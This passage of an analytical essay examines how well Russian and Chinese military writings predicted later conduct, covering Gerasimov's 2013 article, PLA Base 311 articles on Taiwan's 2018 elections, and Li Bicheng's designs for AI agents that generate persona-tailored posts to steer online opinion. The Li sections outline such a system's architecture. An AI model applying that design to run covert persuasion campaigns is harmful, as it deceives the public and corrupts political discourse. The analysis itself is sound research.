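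Bartles then described how Russian officers believe the United States overthrows governments. In their view, Washington used to find a pretext and invade, but now it first builds up an opposition through broadcasters, social media and non-governmental organisations. As unrest spreads, special forces and private contractors quietly join in. Washington then uses the government's attempts to restore order as a reason for sanctions or a no-fly zone. Once the government falls, peacekeepers arrive and a friendlier one takes over. On this reading, Gerasimov's diagram shows what the United States might do to a country like Libya, or to Russia.

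He also noticed that Western governments treat sanctions and diplomatic pressure as ways of avoiding war, while Russian officers count them as part of it. A reader who misses this difference may take "four to one" as a formula for propaganda, although much of the larger share is ordinary economic and diplomatic pressure.

Earlier speeches to the same academy strengthen Bartles's case. Bilban and Grininger (2019), in *Was bleibt von der „Gerasimov-Doktrin“?*, compared them and found that they already contained many of Gerasimov's supposedly new ideas. In December 2009 the deputy chief of the General Staff, V. V. Smirnov, described "wars of a new generation" in which an attacker discredits a country's leaders, weakens its will to resist, bombs it, and installs a puppet regime. His examples were Yugoslavia, Afghanistan and Iraq. Nikolai Makarov, Gerasimov's predecessor, spoke in 2010 of a shift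 towards political, economic and informational means and subversion. In 2012 he said that influence through information opened wide asymmetrical possibilities for reducing an enemy's fighting potential, a sentence that Gerasimov repeated almost word for word.

### The case that the article still signalled Russian practice

Several writers accept that Gerasimov published no doctrine but still think the article revealed what Russia would do. Soklakov, in *Russian Military Thought Throughout the 2010s*, accepts that it was not a blueprint for invading Ukraine but argues that it outlined the main principles of Russia's campaign there between 2014 and 2022. Gudrun Persson and Carolina Vendil Pallin of Sweden's defence research agency wrote in June 2014 that Russia had used in Ukraine all of the non-military means on Gerasimov's list. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) counted Galeotti's apology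 among the "strange turns" in the Western debate about Russia.

Their best argument is that Russian officers have long discussed their own offensive ideas by ascribing them to the other side, a tradition Galeotti acknowledges in a later book chapter, *The view from the Kremlin*. If Gerasimov was doing this, Bartles's distinction between describing and proposing fails. Galeotti thinks he was not, because Russian military writing and his own conversations with officers show that they sincerely regard hybrid war as an American invention. He adds that a real new method would have had to appear in training programmes and purchases. This second argument is stronger, because an outsider can check it. The conversations are weaker evidence. A retired General Staff officer told him in April 2014 that Russia had been slow to recognise the weapon the West was developing, but an officer talking to a Western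 scholar a month after the annexation of Crimea had good reason to present Russia as the target.

A general who sincerely believes that his enemy wins by such methods also has a motive to copy them. Galeotti himself wrote in a 2018 journal article, quoted in Automatic Ballpoint's *There is no 'new way of war'* (2018), that a largely misguided but genuine fear of Western subversion had put the Kremlin on a war footing. He added that the Kremlin used such means with "greater enthusiasm and less restraint".

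The text itself is some help, because Gerasimov separates description from recommendation. The passages on protest potential and internal opposition describe modern conflict in general, while others set tasks for Russia. He calls on Russia to "perfect activities in the information space", including the protection of its own facilities, which implies that defence was not the whole task. He also wants simpler procedures for sending troops across borders and through foreign airspace, and a system for the armed defence of Russian interests abroad. One of the graphics that the newspaper left out listed the legal grounds for using force outside Russia, including the protection of Russian citizens. Gerasimov's requests foreshadowed 2014 better than the famous paragraph did. In Crimea, Russian soldiers played the main role from the beginning, whereas in his account of modern conflict soldiers supplement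 other measures. The war in the Donbas region, with its local separatists, Russian adventurers and heavy propaganda, fits that account better.

The reply is therefore partly right. The article was evidence that the General Staff wanted more freedom to act abroad and a larger role in information operations. It was weak evidence for a campaign of subversion against Ukraine, because Russian generals had been making similar general remarks for years, and such a speech was almost as likely if Russia had no such campaign in mind.

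### Where the readers went wrong

Commentators mistook a speech for a doctrine. In Russian usage a military doctrine is a foundational state document, and Russia already had one, dating from 2010. McDermott's article for the Jamestown Foundation reports that in late January 2013, around the time of the speech, Gerasimov also presented Putin with a classified defence plan that 49 government departments had helped to draw up. Outsiders could not read the plan, so they treated the speech as if it were the plan. One contributor to Small Wars Journal listed the "Gerasimov Doctrine" beside Russia's security strategies as a text that codified nonlinear war, and traced it to a different speech. The mistake was easier to make because neither Coalson nor the writers who relied on him passed on the editors' front-page note about the occasion, and many commentators did not read Russian and had only the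 translation.

Galeotti also points to Gerasimov's job as chief of staff, which included lobbying for the armed forces. In early 2013 the Kremlin was worried about uprisings, and Gerasimov was telling the leadership that political threats were also military ones, that the armed forces had an answer, and that they deserved the money for it. An analyst who overlooks this motive will read his argument for funding as a war plan.

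Readers also mistook a description of the adversary for a statement of intent. This error can occur with any military that studies its rivals, and it affects how people read Chinese articles on American methods. An analyst can reduce the risk by asking who is supposed to be acting in each sentence, then looking for an order, a budget or a training course that turns the description into a task. Gerasimov spoke openly when he wanted to present Russia's own methods abroad. The Jamestown Foundation's *Gerasimov Appeals for Military Science to Forge New Forms of Combat* reports that in 2019 he told the same academy about a "strategy of limited actions" drawn from Russia's experience in Syria.

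The opposite mistake is to assume that a text about the enemy reveals nothing about its author. The journal Russia in Global Affairs has used the retraction to argue that a US strategy was "passed off as the Russian one", but this argument leaves out what Russia did in Ukraine.

Finally, commentators found a master plan because the article seemed to fit what had just happened. Coalson wrote that he was struck by how closely it mirrored his own observations of the crisis. But a list that includes political, economic, informational and humanitarian measures, special forces, internal opposition and peacekeepers will match almost any modern conflict. The chief of staff also addresses the academy nearly every year, so anyone searching afterwards had several speeches to choose from. The CIA's analysts had made the same kind of claim about Yugoslavia. Commentators could quote the paragraph on protest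 as the key to Crimea without having to explain why the passages on robots and territorial defence had no part in it.

The misreading had practical effects. In *The West Fears Russia's Hybrid Warfare. They're Missing the Bigger Picture*, Ng and Rumer (2019) warned that focusing only on hybrid warfare misrepresents how the Kremlin uses power. The Internet Governance Project argued that the misreading had helped lead Americans to treat social media as a security threat.

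### What a reader could have forecast in 2013

The table lists forecasts that a careful reader might have considered in March 2013, with only the article to go on.

| Forecast | Basis in the article | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's leaders will treat mass protests as a Western form of attack | The opening on the Arab Spring | Correct. Gerasimov said so at a Moscow conference in May 2014, and the 2015 security strategy lists colour revolutions as a threat |
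| The armed forces will seek a larger role in information operations | The call to "perfect activities in the information space" | Correct. By Galeotti's account their demand for "Information Troops" had borne fruit by the time of Crimea |
| Russia will use its forces abroad more readily | The passages on borders, peacekeeping and armed defence of interests | Correct in Ukraine from 2014 and in Syria from 2015 |
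| Russia will seize Crimea | None. Gerasimov does not mention Ukraine | Happened, but the article gave no warning |
| Large frontal battles will become rare | The statement that they are "gradually becoming a thing of the past" | Wrong for Russia's own war in Ukraine after the full-scale invasion of 2022 |

Gerasimov wrote very little about online influence in the article. He remarked that others had used information networks in North Africa to influence state structures and the population, but he did not describe fake accounts or any other technique. He mentioned artificial intelligence only in connection with military robots.

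The article also contributed less to the correct forecasts than the table suggests. Russia had fought Georgia in 2008, changed its law in 2009 to allow operations abroad, and seen large protests at home in 2011 and 2012. Someone who knew this could reasonably have made the same three predictions without ever hearing of Gerasimov's speech. The article's clearest addition was detail on what the General Staff still lacked, such as agreed procedures for crossing borders and using foreign airspace.

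## Base 311's articles and Taiwan's 2018 elections

The staff of Base 311, a PLA unit that directs propaganda and psychological operations at Taiwan, wrote about Taiwan for seven years, whereas Gerasimov described war in general and never mentioned Ukraine. Several of the unit's articles discuss how to influence Taiwanese people through social media. In November 2018 Taiwan held local elections, and its security officials accused China of using fake accounts to interfere. The articles match events more closely here than in any other Chinese case.

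Writing in China Brief in April 2021, more than two years after Taiwan's 2018 elections, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Jessica Drun traced articles by Base 311's staff. In his 2024 testimony, Beauchamp-Mustafaga called the base the PLA's only known operational unit dedicated to influence operations.

### The unit and its publications

Base 311, also known as Unit 61716, used to answer to the PLA's General Political Department. When the PLA reorganised from late 2015, the base seems to have moved to the Strategic Support Force. In the Global Taiwan Institute's *The Role of PLA Base 311 in Political Warfare Against Taiwan* (2017), Elsa Kania inferred the move from personnel transfers and stressed that it was not yet certain. *國家安全局因應中共網路戰威脅之策略與執行成效* (2020), a report by Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan, on how the country's intelligence service handles Chinese cyber threats, stated the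 move as fact.

The base's main radio channel is Voice of the Strait. Mark Stokes, who co-wrote a 2013 study of PLA political warfare, thinks the Huayi Broadcasting Company is probably another of the base's units, operating as a commercial company. Huayi's staff wrote most of the articles before 2018, so these count as Base 311 articles only if Stokes is right. They appeared in periodicals such as *Southeast Communication*, *China Broadcasting* and *Modern Taiwan Studies*. Someone who read only military journals would have missed them, and even a reader who found them would have needed to know about Huayi's possible link to the base to recognize their relevance.

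### Lessons from Taiwan's politics, 2011 to 2016

The series begins in September 2011 with a survey of Taiwan's microblogs, signed by Ai Ran, an online editor at Huayi. Ai advised China to spread propaganda on social media, including Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform that already had Taiwanese users. Ai also recommended that propagandists start and steer topics, invite pro-China experts to open accounts, and use blogs and forums. "Ai Ran" may be a pseudonym of Huayi's director, Ai Songru, in which case the article would carry more weight than an editor's suggestions.

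In November 2014, staff of Huayi and Voice of the Strait urged propagandists to study young Taiwanese, copy their vocabulary and spread material on Facebook and Twitter. They still saw social media mainly as a way to support radio, the medium they worked in.

Two events in Taiwan in 2014 had a stronger effect on Base 311's articles. In the spring, students of the Sunflower Movement occupied the legislature to stop a trade agreement with China. In November, Ko Wen-je won the Taipei mayoralty after a campaign that relied heavily on social media. An August 2015 article credited social media with much of his success among young voters and noted that he had used big data to adjust his messages. It also expressed concern that social media was turning opposition to one agreement into hostility towards China as a whole. A month later, another article called the internet the "fuse" of the Sunflower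 Movement and recommended setting up sites on Taiwanese social networks and building a following.

In January 2016 Tsai Ing-wen won the presidency for the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing regards as separatist. Later that year Wang Fangzhou of Huayi complained that her victory had made Taiwan's media more pro-independence. He called on China to "strengthen awareness of online public opinion intervention" (强化网络舆论干预意识). His proposals were milder than the covert manipulation this phrase suggests in English. He wanted cartoons and videos that looked less like propaganda, more online opinion leaders, and mainland scholars who would join Taiwanese online media and argue with users there. He also praised the "Diba Expedition", in which mainland internet users flooded Taiwanese Facebook pages with comments. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun infer that he was still thinking of people,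 not bots.

### Sounding Taiwanese, and the call for equipment

In a November 2017 article, Lai Dongwei, a graduate student at the PLA's Nanjing Political Institute, advised propagandists to write with a "Taiwanese flavor" and warned that one sentence in a northern mainland style would expose its writer. Taiwanese users mix Mandarin with Southern Min, a Chinese language common in Taiwan and in the mainland province of Fujian. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun take the article as a sign that the wish to manipulate Taiwanese social media had spread throughout the PLA. One student's article is weak evidence for that, especially since Lai comes from the Fujian area and probably speaks Southern Min, which would be enough to explain his choice of subject.

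The last article before the elections appeared in *National Defense Technology* in October 2018. Liu Huiyan and three co-authors, from Base 311 and the National University of Defense Technology, discussed the equipment needed for cognitive domain operations. They said there was too little research on tools for the main social networks, naming Facebook, Twitter and the messaging app LINE. They asked for faster work on software to publish on such platforms in real time, deep-learning voice synthesis, and big-data analysis of users' sentiment. They also proposed leasing or buying channels and capabilities from "local" partners and keeping the arrangement secret.

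Two details of the translation affect how threatening the article looks. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun read the request for deep learning as an interest in deepfakes, but the passage they quote is about synthetic voices, which a unit that runs radio stations could also put to ordinary use. The second detail is the word "local", which in PLA usage normally refers to civilian bodies inside China, such as propaganda offices in Fujian. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun mention this reading but think the word may refer here to willing or unwitting Taiwanese partners. The article's demand for secrecy is consistent with both readings.

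The base's interest in automation continued after the elections, when Li Bicheng and one of its researchers wrote about software agents for guiding online opinion.

### What officials and reporters saw in 2018

On 24 November 2018, Taiwan held elections for nine kinds of local office. The DPP did badly, and its most surprising defeat was in the southern city of Kaohsiung, where Han Kuo-yu won for the Kuomintang (KMT), which favours closer ties with China.

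Three weeks earlier, a source in Taiwan's National Security Bureau had told the Taipei Times (2018) that China was creating fake accounts to interfere, as practice for the 2020 presidential election. According to the source, Chinese outlets such as the *Global Times* published a story, then either the PLA's cyber troops or the "50 Cent Army", internet users whom Beijing pays to post, edited and reposted it on LINE, YouTube and PTT, Taiwan's largest bulletin board. Two YouTube channels had each put out nearly 1,000 videos in six months and gained almost 30,000 Taiwanese followers. The bureau's director-general, Peng Sheng-chu, told legislators that Beijing and the PLA were behind a propaganda campaign. Leu Wen-jong, head of the Justice Ministry's Investigation Bureau, claimed to have 33 pieces of intelligence on interference. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, he also claimed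 to have solid evidence that China's Taiwan Affairs Office had paid for a vote-buying scheme.

These officials spoke before the vote, so they were not making excuses for a defeat, though they served a government that China wanted to weaken. Their accusation was also broader than the later literature suggests. The bureau's source described a PLA organisation that dated from the end of 2015 and had about 300,000 personnel, which fits the whole Strategic Support Force. The newspaper's account does not name Base 311.

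The best-known evidence about Han came in June 2019, when the journalist Paul Huang reported in *Foreign Policy* that a professional group from China had promoted Han on Facebook. Huang examined a fan group with six administrators, and according to Asia Times, the Facebook and LinkedIn profiles of three of them showed ties to the Chinese technology company Tencent, Peking University and public relations firms. Hsiao (2019) noted in *China helped Han win election* that there was no evidence Han had colluded with the group. The profiles point to people in China but not to any military unit, and The Diplomat (2019) called the evidence from these elections circumstantial.

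Other studies had a similar limitation. The US think tank the Atlantic Council (2020) described fake personas and nationalist trolling that increased during cross-strait tension, a pattern that patriotic volunteers would also produce. Graphika's *Detecting Digital Fingerprints* reported false claims about a referendum on same-sex marriage, such as that there would be no more "moms and dads". Taiwanese opponents of same-sex marriage had their own reasons to spread such claims. The report concluded that nobody had publicly shared clear evidence linking the disinformation to mainland actors.

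### What later investigations added

Taiwan's government never published a declassified account of 2018 like the one that US intelligence agencies released on Russia and the 2016 election. The National Security Bureau came closest in May 2019, when it told the legislature that China was copying the methods Russia had used to annex Crimea. It described four routes for disinformation:

- China reworks a real news event and sends it back to Taiwan.
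- It alters material on a controversy to change how people see it.
- Chinese media invent a story and use channels they control to spread it.
- Sympathisers in Taiwan steer opinion under Chinese guidance.

The routes are general patterns that the bureau did not link to particular units. The Control Yuan's report repeats them and includes the Investigation Bureau's admission that it could seldom trace false information to its source. The National Security Bureau began collecting such material systematically only in April 2018, so part of that year's apparent surge may be due to closer monitoring.

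Attribution did not become much easier. *Anti-Taiwan influence operation shows shift in tactics* (2023), a study by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, reports that the Investigation Bureau again could not build a conclusive case in 2021. A paper on the website of Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense lists Base 311 as one of many possible actors. It also describes a mass deletion of PTT accounts in which investigators could not prove a foreign origin.

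Some of the boldest claims about 2018 came from Wang Liqiang, who presented himself in late 2019 as a defecting Chinese spy. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taiwan Election* lists his claims of 200,000 fake accounts, 20 internet companies, and 1.5 billion yuan for Taiwanese media that would promote Han. Wang wanted asylum, which gave him reason to exaggerate, and his account does not support the idea that Base 311 was in charge.

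In December 2019, a month before the presidential election, Facebook removed 118 pages, 99 groups and 51 accounts that supported Han. Researchers at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center observed that members of one removed group soon formed a replacement with 17,054 members and several of the same administrators. Administrators who can rebuild a group that quickly probably have many real followers, and such groups are hard to distinguish from a domestic fan movement.

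The most specific allegation surfaced in December 2025. Chinascope's *Leaked Audio Allegedly Reveals PLA Interferences With Taiwan’s Elections* summarises a Taiwanese news report on recordings from 2018, in which a Strategic Support Force officer surnamed Ding talks to Qi Zhongxiang, head of the Beijing company Womin. The PLA had allegedly given its 56th Research Institute 20 million yuan, about $3 million, to buy a system from Womin for analysing public opinion in Taiwan. Ding talks about spending 5 million yuan on the 2018 elections and the rest on 2020 if the first attempt worked, and calls the Kaohsiung race strategically critical.

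If the recordings are genuine, they are much better evidence of PLA involvement than any article, because they contain a buyer, a price and a target. They also match one of the requests in the October 2018 article, for sentiment analysis. But the buyer was a computing institute, not Base 311. Qi's boast that his company had "monitored and controlled" six million Taiwanese Facebook accounts, equal to about a quarter of the population, should also be treated with caution, because he was talking to a customer and had reason to exaggerate. The phrase may translate 監控, which ordinarily means "to monitor", and a company can monitor public accounts without running any of them.

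DFRLab's *Targeting Taiwan* (2024) reports that, according to Taiwanese officials, senior Chinese leaders met to coordinate their influence efforts for the 2024 presidential election and hide Beijing's part in them. If so, direction came from well above any single base. Graphika's *Agitate the Debate* found accounts that had posed as Taiwanese users since at least May 2022 but did not attribute them to anyone. The Strategist's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* described AI-made material around the same vote. After the local elections of 28 November 2026, three Taiwanese civil society groups found Facebook pages that attracted readers with pet and travel content before turning to politics. Radio Free Asia's *AI假账号、政治迷因、广告投放 中国介入台湾地方选举多管齐下* (2026) reports that management data and advertising payments tied some of the accounts to China. This evidence is firmer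 than anything public about 2018, but it does not identify an organisation.

As of 2021, academic researchers in Taiwan had not tested the articles either. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun noticed that these researchers called cognitive domain operations 认知领域作战 or 认知作战, while the PLA's most authoritative texts use 认知域作战. They concluded that the researchers were not looking at the right sources.

### Articles chosen after the event

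Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun acknowledged that they already knew about the accusation when they searched for texts that might explain it. Their collection therefore shows that Base 311's staff wrote about Taiwanese social media, but not how often such writing comes before an operation. The table compares the main recommendations with what observers later reported.

| Year | Recommendation | What observers reported |
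|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Reach Taiwanese people through Weibo and encourage other Chinese platforms to enter Taiwan | Propaganda bodies did use Weibo and WeChat, but the 2018 accusation concerned PTT, LINE and YouTube |
| 2014 | Use Facebook and Twitter to extend radio propaganda | Radio had little place in reports of the online campaign |
| 2015 | Set up sites on Taiwanese networks and build a following | The closest match: YouTube channels and, if Huang is right, a group for Han |
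| 2016 | Send mainland scholars to argue with Taiwanese users | Officials described fake accounts, not scholars |
| 2017 | Write like a Taiwanese | Operators knew local controversies, but much of the content came from the *Global Times* |
| 2018 | Develop voice synthesis and sentiment analysis | The recordings allege that another PLA body bought sentiment analysis. No report of synthetic voices in 2018 |

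The August 2015 article analysed a Taiwanese politician's successful campaign. Every party in Taiwan could draw the same lesson from that campaign, and Han's own supporters had an obvious reason to organise on Facebook, so the Facebook groups for Han may not show that the PLA acted on the article. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun write that its conclusions "appear to have been turned into actions" in those groups, and a reader who picks out the 2015 row will similarly see a plan that the PLA carried out.

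Another weakness of the articles as evidence is that they were written by broadcasters, engineers and a student, none of whom is known to have taken part in decisions about the elections. Their repeated advice to embrace social media suggests that they were trying to persuade colleagues who preferred radio. This is evidence of interest at the working level and of some resistance among their superiors or peers.

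Using the October 2018 article as evidence that the PLA interfered also risks circular reasoning. In 2024 Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged it likely that the article reflected preparations for the elections, citing the base's long focus on Taiwan, the platforms in the article, and Taiwan's claim that the PLA had been involved. Because this reading of the article rests partly on Taiwan's accusation, it cannot independently support that accusation. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and thinks the accusation is three times as likely if the PLA interfered as if it did not. The accusation raises the reader's estimate that the PLA interfered to 75 per cent. Counting the article as separate evidence of the same weight raises it to 90 per cent. Both ratios are invented, but any similar pair would have the same effect.

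### What a reader could have forecast before the vote

A reader of these articles at the end of 2017 could have made a reasonable forecast about the target, but so could anyone who knew that Base 311 existed to influence Taiwan. The articles were more useful for forecasting platforms. The August 2015 article listed Facebook, Twitter, PTT, YouTube, LINE, WeChat and the microblog Plurk as influential. This list includes every platform that the bureau's source named in 2018. Many people in Taiwan could have written a similar list, but it at least shows that the base's staff had noticed PTT, which few foreigners use. The passages that Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun report from the October 2018 article, the one published closest to the vote, mention neither PTT nor YouTube.

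The articles are most useful for understanding motive. A baseline forecaster would already have accounted for Beijing's public dislike of the DPP. The 2015 articles explain why social media in particular alarmed people in Base 311, who believed it had helped young Taiwanese organise against China without the help of parties or newspapers, and so threatened unification in the long run. That belief gave them a reason to keep working on social media between elections as well as during them.

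The articles were less useful for predicting timing than a calendar of Taiwan's elections, because they followed Taiwanese events instead of preceding Chinese ones. The protests and the mayoral race of 2014 prompted the articles of 2015, and Tsai's victory prompted the one of 2016. The October 2018 article was no exception, although it appeared a few weeks before the vote. Journals usually take months to print a submission, and no engineer could have built the equipment it called for in the time left. Its remarks about missing research suggest that the authors thought the PLA lacked such tools in 2018, but an operation with human posters would not have needed them.

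On the public evidence, the forecast would also have failed in naming Base 311. A PLA unit may have interfered, if the recordings are authentic, but Base 311's involvement remains unconfirmed eight years later. Analysts who know of only one unit for influence operations will tend to attribute whatever they find to it, and the candidates in the 2018 record alone include the 56th Research Institute, the Taiwan Affairs Office and the 50 Cent Army. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun concluded in 2021 that the PLA, and Base 311 above all, had clearly prepared a campaign and "may have executed" it. They were suitably cautious about execution, but their claim about preparation goes too far, because an article calling for preparation does not show that it took place.

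Nobody has shown that Chinese activity changed the result in 2018. After the defeat, the DPP blamed its own shortcomings, though Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun suspect it also wanted to avoid a partisan fight over foreign interference. The bureau's source had described the local elections as practice for 2020, when Beijing would aim to get friendly candidates elected. Han ran for president against Tsai in January 2020 and lost. In *When Election Interference Fails*, Fairman partly credits social media, the government's countermeasures and Taiwanese civil society.

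## Li Bicheng's papers and RAND's 2023 forecast

Beauchamp-Mustafaga looked for Base 311's articles only after Taiwan had accused China of interfering in its elections. In September 2023, he and four RAND colleagues published a forecast based on Chinese military writing. They studied one researcher, Li Bicheng, who had been designing systems to steer online opinion since at least 2016, and argued that generative AI had made his designs feasible for China. At the time, they had no evidence that Beijing was using generative AI to write and publish social media posts. Later events are therefore a fairer test of their forecast than of the readings of Gerasimov or Base 311, most of which came after the fact.

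### Li's career

Li worked at PLA research institutions until 2016, when he moved in mid-career. He is now a professor at Huaqiao University in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying and Love*, a study by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues that RAND published in October 2024, has a chapter on his career and funding.

*An Adaptive Evolution Modeling Method of Internet Public Opinions*, a paper from Li's army years, describes a way to forecast online opinion. Zhou and Li gave the PLA's Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou as their address. Their method checks how online discussion of a topic has behaved so far, for instance whether it is stable or moves in cycles, then picks the most suitable of four standard statistical models to predict the short-term trend. The method is designed to forecast opinion, not change it, and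 a newspaper or police force could use it as readily as an army.

Li's current ties to the PLA are partly inferred. Marcellino and colleagues judged in 2023 that he "likely" kept them because he continued to publish with military co-authors. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the congressional commission a few months later that Li also still received PLA money, but did not name a grant. The two grants named in the 2023 paper come from the National Social Science Fund, a state fund that supports civilian academics, and their numbers suggest awards in 2014 and 2019. Funding over that many years shows that officials thought the subject worth studying, but not that any command had ordered a system.

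### The papers of 2016, 2019 and 2020

In October 2016 Li published a model for a "system of online public opinion struggle" in *National Defense Technology*. "Struggle" is the Party's word for contesting hostile ideas. He wanted the PLA to improve at "online information deception" and "online public opinion guidance", and Marcellino and colleagues took this as a clear statement of intent. "Deception" supports their reading, but "guidance" is more ambiguous because the Party also uses the word for steering opinion at home. Xi Jinping used the word in January 2019 when he urged the Politburo to study how AI could help produce and distribute news.

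Li published his next important paper in June 2019 with Hu Huaping and Xiong Yao, one of whom worked at Base 311. Marcellino and colleagues took this as a sign of Li's special importance. They added that Taiwan had just accused the unit of election interference, but the accusation that newspapers reported in 2018 concerned the PLA's cyber troops in general.

Li complained in the 2019 paper that "post generation is mechanized without regard for personality, occupation, and age differences", which made posts easy to identify and delete. RAND researchers have differed on whose posts he meant. In 2023 they applied the complaint to traditional social bots and trolls, but in his 2024 testimony Beauchamp-Mustafaga presented the same sentence as a description of the PLA's "current shortcomings". If Li was criticising bots in general, he was only setting out a technical problem, as most such papers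 do, whereas criticising the PLA's bots would be admitting that it had some. The quoted words fit both readings, so they are poor evidence that the PLA was running bots in 2019.

Li proposed a network of software agents, each posting as a particular kind of person. Marcellino and colleagues credit him with accurately predicting the AI capability this would need. He described the need well, but four months earlier OpenAI had presented GPT-2, a model that could write fluent English paragraphs, and had warned that such models could automate fake posts on social media. An attentive engineer in any country could have seen the same opportunity.

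Li wrote the third paper, from October 2020, with Xiong Yao and two new co-authors. RAND translates its title as "Simulation Deduction Model and System Construction for Intelligent Online Public Opinion Guidance". "Deduction" is a literal rendering of 推演, which Chinese officers use for working through a scenario, as in a wargame, so the title suggests a system for rehearsing campaigns as well as running them. *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns* (Yang, 2024), an article from The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Party, reports that RAND found Chinese researchers developing such a test environment. They were building a simulated "supernetwork" from real data, cognitive science and network models to see whether generated posts moved opinion in the intended direction.

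RAND's caption for the 2020 diagram also changed. In September 2023, RAND described the diagram as a vision for "Generative AI–Driven" manipulation. In the February 2024 testimony, the caption read "AI-Driven", which is closer to what an author could have meant in 2020. A reader who saw only the 2023 version might think Li had been writing about tools like ChatGPT two years before ChatGPT existed.

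### How the proposed system fits together

In Li's design, a command centre sends the software an assessment of current opinion and an order to guide that opinion with a given theme, tone and style. The software then chooses a suitable text generator from several trained in advance, which writes posts with the traits of a certain kind of person. A separate part of the system chooses when and how to intervene, and adjusts as opinion shifts. The last part publishes the posts on various websites and coordinates the agents so that they support each other.

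Language models clearly help with the writing. Marcellino and colleagues thought the models might also help with timing, publication and coordination, because newer ones can plan a task, attempt it and revise the plan. RAND's redrawn version of the diagram has no part for obtaining accounts or for keeping platforms from deleting them, although Li complained about deletions in 2019. More natural posts would help prevent deletion, but platforms can also find fake accounts by other means, such as shared internet addresses.

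A Washington Times (2024) news report on RAND's later study described a larger system around this core. The system would also monitor opinion, block hostile content, and produce images, sound and video to suit each audience. Staff would still oversee the process, under an "online public opinion struggle command and control center", a name that resembles the title of Li's 2016 paper. Its listed outlets include text messages, email, the Chinese microblog platform Sina Weibo, Facebook and X. China blocks Facebook and X, so their inclusion suggests that Li had both foreign and domestic audiences in mind.

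### What RAND forecast in September 2023

Marcellino and colleagues divided online manipulation into three generations. The first consists of simple bots that repeat posts written by people. In the second, bots post at more humanlike hours and early machine learning produces crude fake videos. The third uses generative AI to write tailored text and make realistic pictures at scale. The researchers put China's known use of AI in the second generation, including fake profile pictures and synthetic presenters supplied by a British company. By these definitions, more AI-made profile pictures would not show that their forecast had come true.

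The RAND researchers argued that China would soon be able to reach the third generation and that the PLA would want to. At least 30 Chinese companies, universities and institutes were developing generative models by April 2023. When Baidu launched its chatbot that March, its chief executive admitted that its English was weaker than its Chinese, which would matter much less in a campaign against Taiwan than in one against the United States. If Chinese models fell short, the PLA could use open models or LLaMA, which had leaked from Meta. Li was the researchers' main example of what the PLA wanted, and they referred more briefly to other military authors.

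RAND researchers drafted the forecast in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and updated it lightly in May. Beauchamp-Mustafaga later found that the PLA had paid little attention to ChatGPT before March. The first draft therefore had to rely on older work such as Li's, and the researchers could add *PLA Daily* articles about ChatGPT only in the May update. This makes the forecast a good test of whether old papers can help predict how a military will use a new technology.

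In its 2023 forecast, RAND advised readers to prepare for a scenario in which the technology improved ever faster, operators combined several models into systems that could run a campaign from end to end, and the threats emerged "in months rather than years". It gave no probability for this scenario. It also wrote that generative AI offered the potential to target the whole United States with tailored content by 2024.

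They also listed reasons for doubt. Models still made errors that an attentive reader could notice. Developing GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million, although the PLA could afford that if its leaders wanted their own model. Nobody had proved a connection between pro-China content and the Chinese government, though most investigators believed there was one. It was also unclear how much such campaigns changed what people thought. Some technical limits were easing as they wrote. In February the models they knew could take in two to four pages of text at a time, and a few months later the limit was eight pages, or reportedly 40.

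Much of the forecast could have been made without Chinese military journals. The director-general of Taiwan's National Security Bureau told legislators in April 2023 that the bureau was watching for Chinese use of generative AI in disinformation. Marcellino and colleagues drew part of their general argument, that language models make influence operations cheaper and harder to detect, from a study by Goldstein, Sastry and others that was unrelated to Li. A careful person who had read only these sources would probably have forecast that some Chinese organisation would try the technology soon. Li's papers concern the PLA, so they add a claim about which organisation it would be, as well as detail about what PLA engineers wanted to build.

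### From "likely" to "harbinger"

RAND's researchers described Li more confidently in the press than in their longer publications. In September 2023 they wrote that he had "likely helped the PLA operationalize AI". In October, *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino, 2023) called him "the ultimate insider" and treated his articles as a "harbinger" of a flood of AI-assisted Chinese operations. It did not mention that he by then worked at a civilian university. It also gave the Party's handling of COVID-19 as an example of an issue on which Li's agents could shape opinion. That example must be the researchers' own, since Li published the design half a year before the pandemic.

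TIME's *The U.S. Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023) argued that its concerns had been validated by a new Microsoft report, which found that some China-affiliated actors began using AI-made images around March 2023. This is weak support for a forecast about Li's system, because Li's agents write posts rather than make images, and Microsoft did not attribute the activity to the PLA. The activity also began after RAND's first draft but six months before publication, so it counts as a successful prediction only if the relevant wording was already in the February text.

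In his February 2024 testimony, Beauchamp-Mustafaga had no direct evidence that the PLA had adopted generative AI, but he used Li's work to argue that at least some people in the PLA were "very likely ready" to use it and might be working on it out of public view. The claim of readiness is modest, and Li's papers support it for Li and his co-authors.

For the October 2024 study, Smith and colleagues drew on more than 220 Chinese-language articles by Li and more than 20 in English. They concluded that language models had become good enough to run his system and that China could probably put it into operation. In an email newsletter announcing the study, RAND wrote that Li "may be" the Chinese military's leading expert on generative AI and "may also be" an advocate of using it for large bot networks.

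The Washington Times dropped these hedges and wrote that, according to the report, Li "is leading the Chinese military into adopting AI". It also wrote that the PLA had already been caught using ChatGPT with Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda network. But Yang's article describes Spamouflage only as a Party-led initiative, and the RAND sentence that the newspaper quotes about the use of AI models has "Beijing" as its subject. Within a few days, Li had gone from a researcher who might advocate a technology to a leader of its adoption, much as Gerasimov's speech had become a doctrine. In this case, the journalists could have checked, because RAND's publications were available in English.

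RAND's researchers did not adopt the stronger version. In a November 2024 video, *Generative AI's Potential Role in Information Warfare*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Marcellino and Narayanan still discussed how the Chinese military "may adopt" the technology against Taiwan.

### The seven tactics as checkable predictions

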